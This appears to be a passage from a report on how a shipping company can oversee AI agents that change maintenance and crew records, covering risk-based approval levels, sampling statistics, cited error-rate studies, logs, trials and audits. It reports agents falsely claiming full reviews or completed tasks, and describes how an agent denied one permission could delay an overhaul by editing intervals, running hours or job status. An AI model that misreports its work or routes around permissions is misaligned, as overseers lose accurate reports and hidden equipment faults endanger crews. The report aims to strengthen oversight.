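One agent can take both harmless and dangerous actions, so a Company should apply the test to each kind of action. The most important factors are how bad an error could be and how easily someone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to allow their AI agents, recommends making reversibility part of the permission decision, because actions of the same type can carry different risks.

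| Agent's action | Worst likely result of an error | Chance to undo it | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a contradiction between two records | An engineer loses a few minutes | Always | Act alone |
| Order routine spares below a price limit | Lost money or a wrong part | Until the supplier ships it | Act alone |
| Move a job on non-critical equipment by a few days | A breakdown without danger | Until the machine fails | Act alone, and tell the engineer |
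| Put near-miss reports in reading order | A serious report waits | Until someone reads it | Act alone, if people read them all |
| Send an officer an offer or a rejection | Someone unfairly loses a job | Hours or days | Act after a person approves |
| Rank officers for a job | Bias that nobody notices | Until the offer goes out | Advise |
| Close a maintenance job or a corrective action | A fault stays hidden | Poor, because nobody looks at closed jobs | Draft |
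| Postpone work on critical equipment | Loss of propulsion or steering | Until the machine fails, perhaps without warning | Draft |
| Change a recorded hour of rest | Fatigue stays hidden | Very poor | No access |

Undoing a database change takes seconds, but only if somebody knows it was made. The table therefore puts closing a job, which looks like clerical work, at the same level as postponing one. For critical equipment, the superintendent should write at least part of the case instead of approving a finished one.

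The right level of oversight can also change from day to day. Postponing an overhaul of one steering gear pump is a minor decision unless the other pump also has overdue work. Software with fixed rules should decide which level applies, because if the agent classified its own actions, the same error could lead it to choose a bad action and underestimate the risk.

### Approvals for 40 ships

Suppose a Company runs 40 ships and its agent takes 200 actions per ship each month. If a person has to approve every action and each approval takes three minutes, the 8,000 monthly approvals take 400 hours, the work of about two and a half full-time staff.

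A reviewer can read a proposal and open one record behind it in three minutes. If the Company hires nobody and its superintendents can spare a combined 40 hours a month, they would have 18 seconds for each approval. The log would still show a name beside every action, even though that person had too little time to check it.

If 5% of the actions, or 400 a month, concern critical equipment or are otherwise hard to undo, reviewing each of them for 15 minutes takes 100 hours. Checking a random 300 of the rest for three minutes each takes another 15 hours. The total is 115 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

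### What 300 clean checks prove

If a reviewer checks 300 random actions and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. This comes from the same formula used to show that ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 test cases. In a month with 8,000 actions, the agent could still be making about 80 errors.

Lowering the limit to eight errors a month would take 3,000 checks, or 150 hours of work, and none of the checks could find an error. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If they recognize only six in ten, 300 checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%, or some 130 errors a month.

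A sample drawn from all 8,000 actions would include only about 15 of the 400 high-risk ones, and finding no errors in those 15 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. People therefore have to review the high-risk actions separately.

The sample has to be random across the whole fleet and the whole month, because 300 checks on the two ships nearest the office can't be used to judge the other 38. If the reviewer finds an error, they should then search for repeats of it, since an AI system may make the same mistake across hundreds or thousands of decisions, as the insurer Chubb points out.

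Sampling also finds errors only after the agent has acted. That is adequate for a misfiled invoice, but if the agent wrongly postpones an overhaul in March, a superintendent who finds out in April may be too late.

### How often do agents get things wrong?

Nobody has published an error rate for agents that edit ships' maintenance records. In the closest evidence from 2026, which covers other shipping tasks and onshore industry, error rates on difficult tasks are far above 1%.

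*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about IMO's rules for dangerous cargo. The best model scored 95.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with an estimated 83.8% for people taking a training course. But the models were weakest on where to stow dangerous goods and which to keep apart, the areas where mistakes are most likely to cause a fire at sea. Even the best scored only 51.5% on stowage codes, which set conditions such as keeping a cargo away from heat. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells training on these rules, and they asked each question only once. Still, a high average score is weak evidence that a model can handle the most dangerous part of a job.

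In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 99 industrial maintenance tasks, such as estimating how much longer an engine would last. The best agent solved 80.8% on its first attempt. Most of the remaining failures involved using tools in the wrong order or stopping too early. None of the tasks involved pumps. The experts who wrote the tasks revised or dropped any that couldn't be solved with the available tools, so real work is probably harder.

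*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two general tests, one simulating customer service. The models often succeeded on one run and failed on another, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. The researchers conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but should not work unattended.

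Adding an agent can even make a good tool worse. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, had seven language models diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the specialist tool's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist tool alone | 83.3% |

When the model's own diagnosis was wrong and the tool's was right, the model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. It gave up a correct diagnosis for the tool's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. A Company that already has a good condition-monitoring system should therefore compare an agent with that system, because comparing it with no system would overstate the agent's benefit.

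These tests are harder than much of a ship's paperwork, and newer models will do better. But a Company can't assume that its agent errs less than once in a hundred actions until it has measured the error rate on its own records.

### Which safeguard catches which error?

The agent could wrongly postpone maintenance by reading the test record of the wrong pump, moving a date that is off limits, or relying on an overhaul that an engineer signed for but never did.

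| Safeguard | Wrong pump's record | Date that is off limits | Overhaul never done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | If they open the record | If the agent has to ask | Rarely |
| Approval only at low confidence | If the agent's confidence is low | If the agent's confidence is low | No |
| Fixed rules | If the rule looks up the pump itself | Yes | No |
| Restricted permissions | No | Yes | No |
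| Logs | Afterwards, if someone reads them | Afterwards, if someone reads them | No |
| Trial beside the old process | If such a case comes up | If such a case comes up | If someone opens the machine |
| Audit | If the auditor picks that case | If the auditor picks that case | If the auditor inspects the machine |

Management of change and drills keep the other safeguards working, but they do not catch individual errors. The error in the last column is the most worrying because only a person at the machine can find it.

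### Approval by a person

Approval fails as oversight when the reviewer stops reading the requests. Experiments on automation bias predict this, and users of AI agents for software work already report it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

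A prompt to approve a change to a ship's records should give the superintendent enough information to judge it, such as "Run fuel pump 1 for another 170 hours before overhaul; standby pump last tested 12 March" rather than "Update job 4471?" *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop means little unless the human can independently see what is happening in it, so the test date should come straight from the database, not from the agent's summary.

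*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let people do more than approve or reject an action. On one from Amazon Web Services, a developer can hand control back to a person, who changes the details before the action goes ahead. On a ship's system, the superintendent could enter the new date, which is harder to do without thinking than pressing a button.

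A Company can also measure whether its reviewers are still reading what the agents produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can review, and notes that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Early signs are falling review times and reviewers missing errors planted as a test.

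### Approval only when the agent is unsure

Reviewing only the cases an agent says it is unsure about might save time, but it could miss many errors because agents can be highly confident when they are wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had the same models estimate the chance that each solution worked. One model's estimates averaged 77%, although only 22% of its solutions worked. Across all models and estimation methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

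Suppose the shipping agent makes 80 errors a month and its confidence is no better. If people reviewed only the proposals with confidence below 70%, about 50 errors would go through unreviewed. The figure could be lower for easier tasks and newer models. Rabanser's team found that the newest models' confidence matched their average success rate much better. But their confidence had not consistently improved at separating successes from failures, and this safeguard depends on that separation.

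*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence can still help to rank cases, though the numbers are not true probabilities. A Company could use the numbers to choose which proposals people read first, as long as it does not use them to decide which ones people skip.

Kaddour's team also told the reviewing model to look for faults instead of asking whether the solution was correct. The share of failed tasks that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. This check is worth running before a proposal reaches a person, but the model still gave nearly half of the failures a high rating.

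### Fixed rules and permissions

Container lines already use software with fixed rules to check dangerous cargo, according to Thomas's team. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read the rule. Fixed software is also better than agents at looking things up. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that many failures in one benchmark of maintenance agents came from invented equipment numbers, miscounted events and made-up sensor readings. An ordinary database query handles such lookups and counts reliably.

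Fixed rules fail when nobody updates them, and they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. IMO revises its dangerous goods rules every two years, and a Company would need to revise its own rules whenever it fits a new pump.

Permissions limit the damage, but *Let the Agent Do It* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result another way. An agent that cannot change the due date of an overhaul might still move it by changing the interval from 8,000 hours to 9,000, adjusting the pump's recorded running hours, or marking the job as done. The Company has to block the outcome, for example by rejecting every change that delays the next overhaul of listed equipment, whichever field it goes through.

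### Logs and the agent's own account

A log is useful only if the software around the agent writes it, rather than the agent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it misleadingly claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

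Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted faults, against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and covered only five scenarios, so the rates may be lower for short jobs. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in software work, where 69.3% of the false claims it collected overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent reported "All tasks complete" after its code had skipped part of the job under some conditions.

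If an agent writes "reviewed all maintenance records for both fuel pumps" in the planned maintenance system, that is not evidence that it did so. The surrounding software can record which entries the agent opened and flag any claim that doesn't match. This check takes no judgment, and it would catch an agent that opened the records for only one pump.

People tend to read logs only after an accident. Unless someone samples them before then, logs help investigators but not overseers.

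### Trials and management of change

Before an agent changes any records, a Company can run it beside the old process for a few months. The agent proposes an action, the superintendent decides without seeing the proposal, and someone compares the two. Each case should run several times, with the engineer's note worded differently, because a single success is weak evidence of reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting how often every repeated trial succeeds, leaves the correct data and has no side effects. Rabanser's team suggests setting minimum scores before an agent moves from pilot to real use. A Company should write these scores down before the trial, so that attachment to the product doesn't influence them.

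A trial can mislead because people check more carefully when they know they are part of one, and because rare emergencies may not come up in three months. Agreement with the old process also doesn't show that an agent is right if the old process is wrong. An agent that matches all of a crewing department's decisions may be relying on the same false rest records. For postponed overhauls, it is better to compare the agent's decisions with what engineers find when they open the machine.

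The result also applies only to the agent that the Company tested, so management of change should require new tests whenever any part of the agent changes. This procedure fails if the supplier updates the model without telling the Company. The procedure should also cover changes in volume. If the agent goes from 200 to 400 actions per ship, each reviewer has half as long to check each action, even though the software is the same.

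### Audits and drills without the agent

Regulators in other industries have begun to find AI-written compliance documents that nobody had checked. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake* reports that the company had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records without checking that they were accurate and compliant. The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself. A shipping company could easily make the same mistake and end up with a neat manual that does not accurately describe its ships.

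Energy Safety Canada, an industry safety body, lets its auditors use AI to improve or summarize notes they have already verified, but not to replace interviews or site inspections. That would be a good rule for ISM audits too, because if one agent writes the records and another audits them, nobody has inspected the equipment.

Drills keep people able to do the work themselves. In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests giving a trainee a reassuring AI summary and then a conflicting observation from a separate source. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state what the summary claims, identify evidence that would confirm or contradict it, name what is still unknown, and explain when to call someone with the authority to decide. In a superintendent's drill, the summary might recommend a week's delay while a message from the engineer reports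 a hot pump.

The Company could also switch the agent off for one ship for a month and have people plan that ship's maintenance. This takes time, and managers will be tempted to skip it when they are busy, as HMNZS Manawanui's crew dropped their machinery drill on the day of the grounding. Tsipursky's proposal comes from an opinion piece, and nobody has yet tested whether such drills preserve skill.

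### Three views on how much to check

Having a person approve every action is simple, makes clear who is answerable, and avoids the risk of misjudging which actions need approval. It is probably right for an owner with one ship and 200 actions a month, where approvals take a manageable ten hours, and it suits the first months of any new agent. With 40 ships, each approval gets only 18 seconds, and the Company would have a record of oversight that did not take place.

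**Approval should depend on risk.** Most people in the industry seem to lean this way. Yagnamurthy reports that in the 2026 survey by Thetius and Marcura, 70% would always check an AI recommendation before an important decision, though many would check routine output less once it had proved reliable. But the Company decides what counts as risky, and it saves money by counting very little. Small errors can also cause larger ones, as when one agent files a part under the wrong name and another postpones an overhaul as a result.

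**Too much checking undoes the safety gains.** Superintendents who spend four hundred hours on approvals could spend that time on board, where they might hear a worn bearing. If an agent finds a contradiction in the records on Monday and the alert waits in a queue until Friday, the checking has made the ship less safe. According to the Singapore Consensus, measurements by Anthropic suggest that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Supervision by exception can therefore work, provided people are watching and know when to step in.

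The third argument is strong for alerts but weak for postponements. Alerts need no approval because they change nothing. If a proposed postponement waits too long for approval, the overhaul stays due on its original date, which is the safer result. A Company can therefore let its agent raise alerts freely and still require a slow, careful decision before any critical job is moved. The drawback is that some overhauls will be done when they could have waited.

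The risk-based approach fits the evidence best for a fleet of any size, if someone other than the agent's sponsor approves how actions are sorted by risk and reviewers spend substantial time on the high-risk ones. It would be a poor choice for a Company that has not measured its agent's errors, because the sorting determines where those errors go unnoticed.

### What the people who check would need to see

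The DPA needs a list of every agent that can affect the ships, including any that a charterer runs, showing each agent's level of authority for each kind of action. The list should also cover informal use of AI tools. The law firm DAC Beachcroft suggests a policy that could bar crew and office staff from asking public AI tools for guidance on safety-critical tasks.

Each month, the DPA should also see a page of figures:

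- how many actions the agent took at each level, and how many people reversed
- the typical time per approval, and the share that reviewers rejected
- how many planted errors the reviewers caught
- what engineers found when they opened machines whose overhauls the agent had proposed to postpone
- every change to the agent's model, permissions or approval steps

A month with 8,000 approvals and no rejections should worry the Designated Person Ashore (DPA) more than a month with 200 rejections. These figures are of little use unless the DPA can have the agent stopped while someone investigates.

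An auditor should choose the cases instead of accepting the Company's examples, and could start with ten postponed jobs. For each, the auditor can compare the log with the original records, ask the approver to explain the decision without looking at the screen, and look at the machine if it is on board. The auditor can also ask someone to stop and restart the agent, and check that its permissions in the software match those in the manual. Korupoju, writing in Cyprus Shipping News, wants training records to show that crews understand a system's limits as well as its functions. An auditor could test that by asking an engineer what information about the pump the agent cannot access.

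Port inspectors have a few hours and no mandate to audit the system. They could still use a one-page list, kept on board, of critical maintenance jobs rescheduled since the last port call. It would show each job's old and new dates, whether software proposed the change, and who approved it. An inspector who finds a leaking pump could then see within a minute whether someone had postponed its overhaul, and ask that person why.
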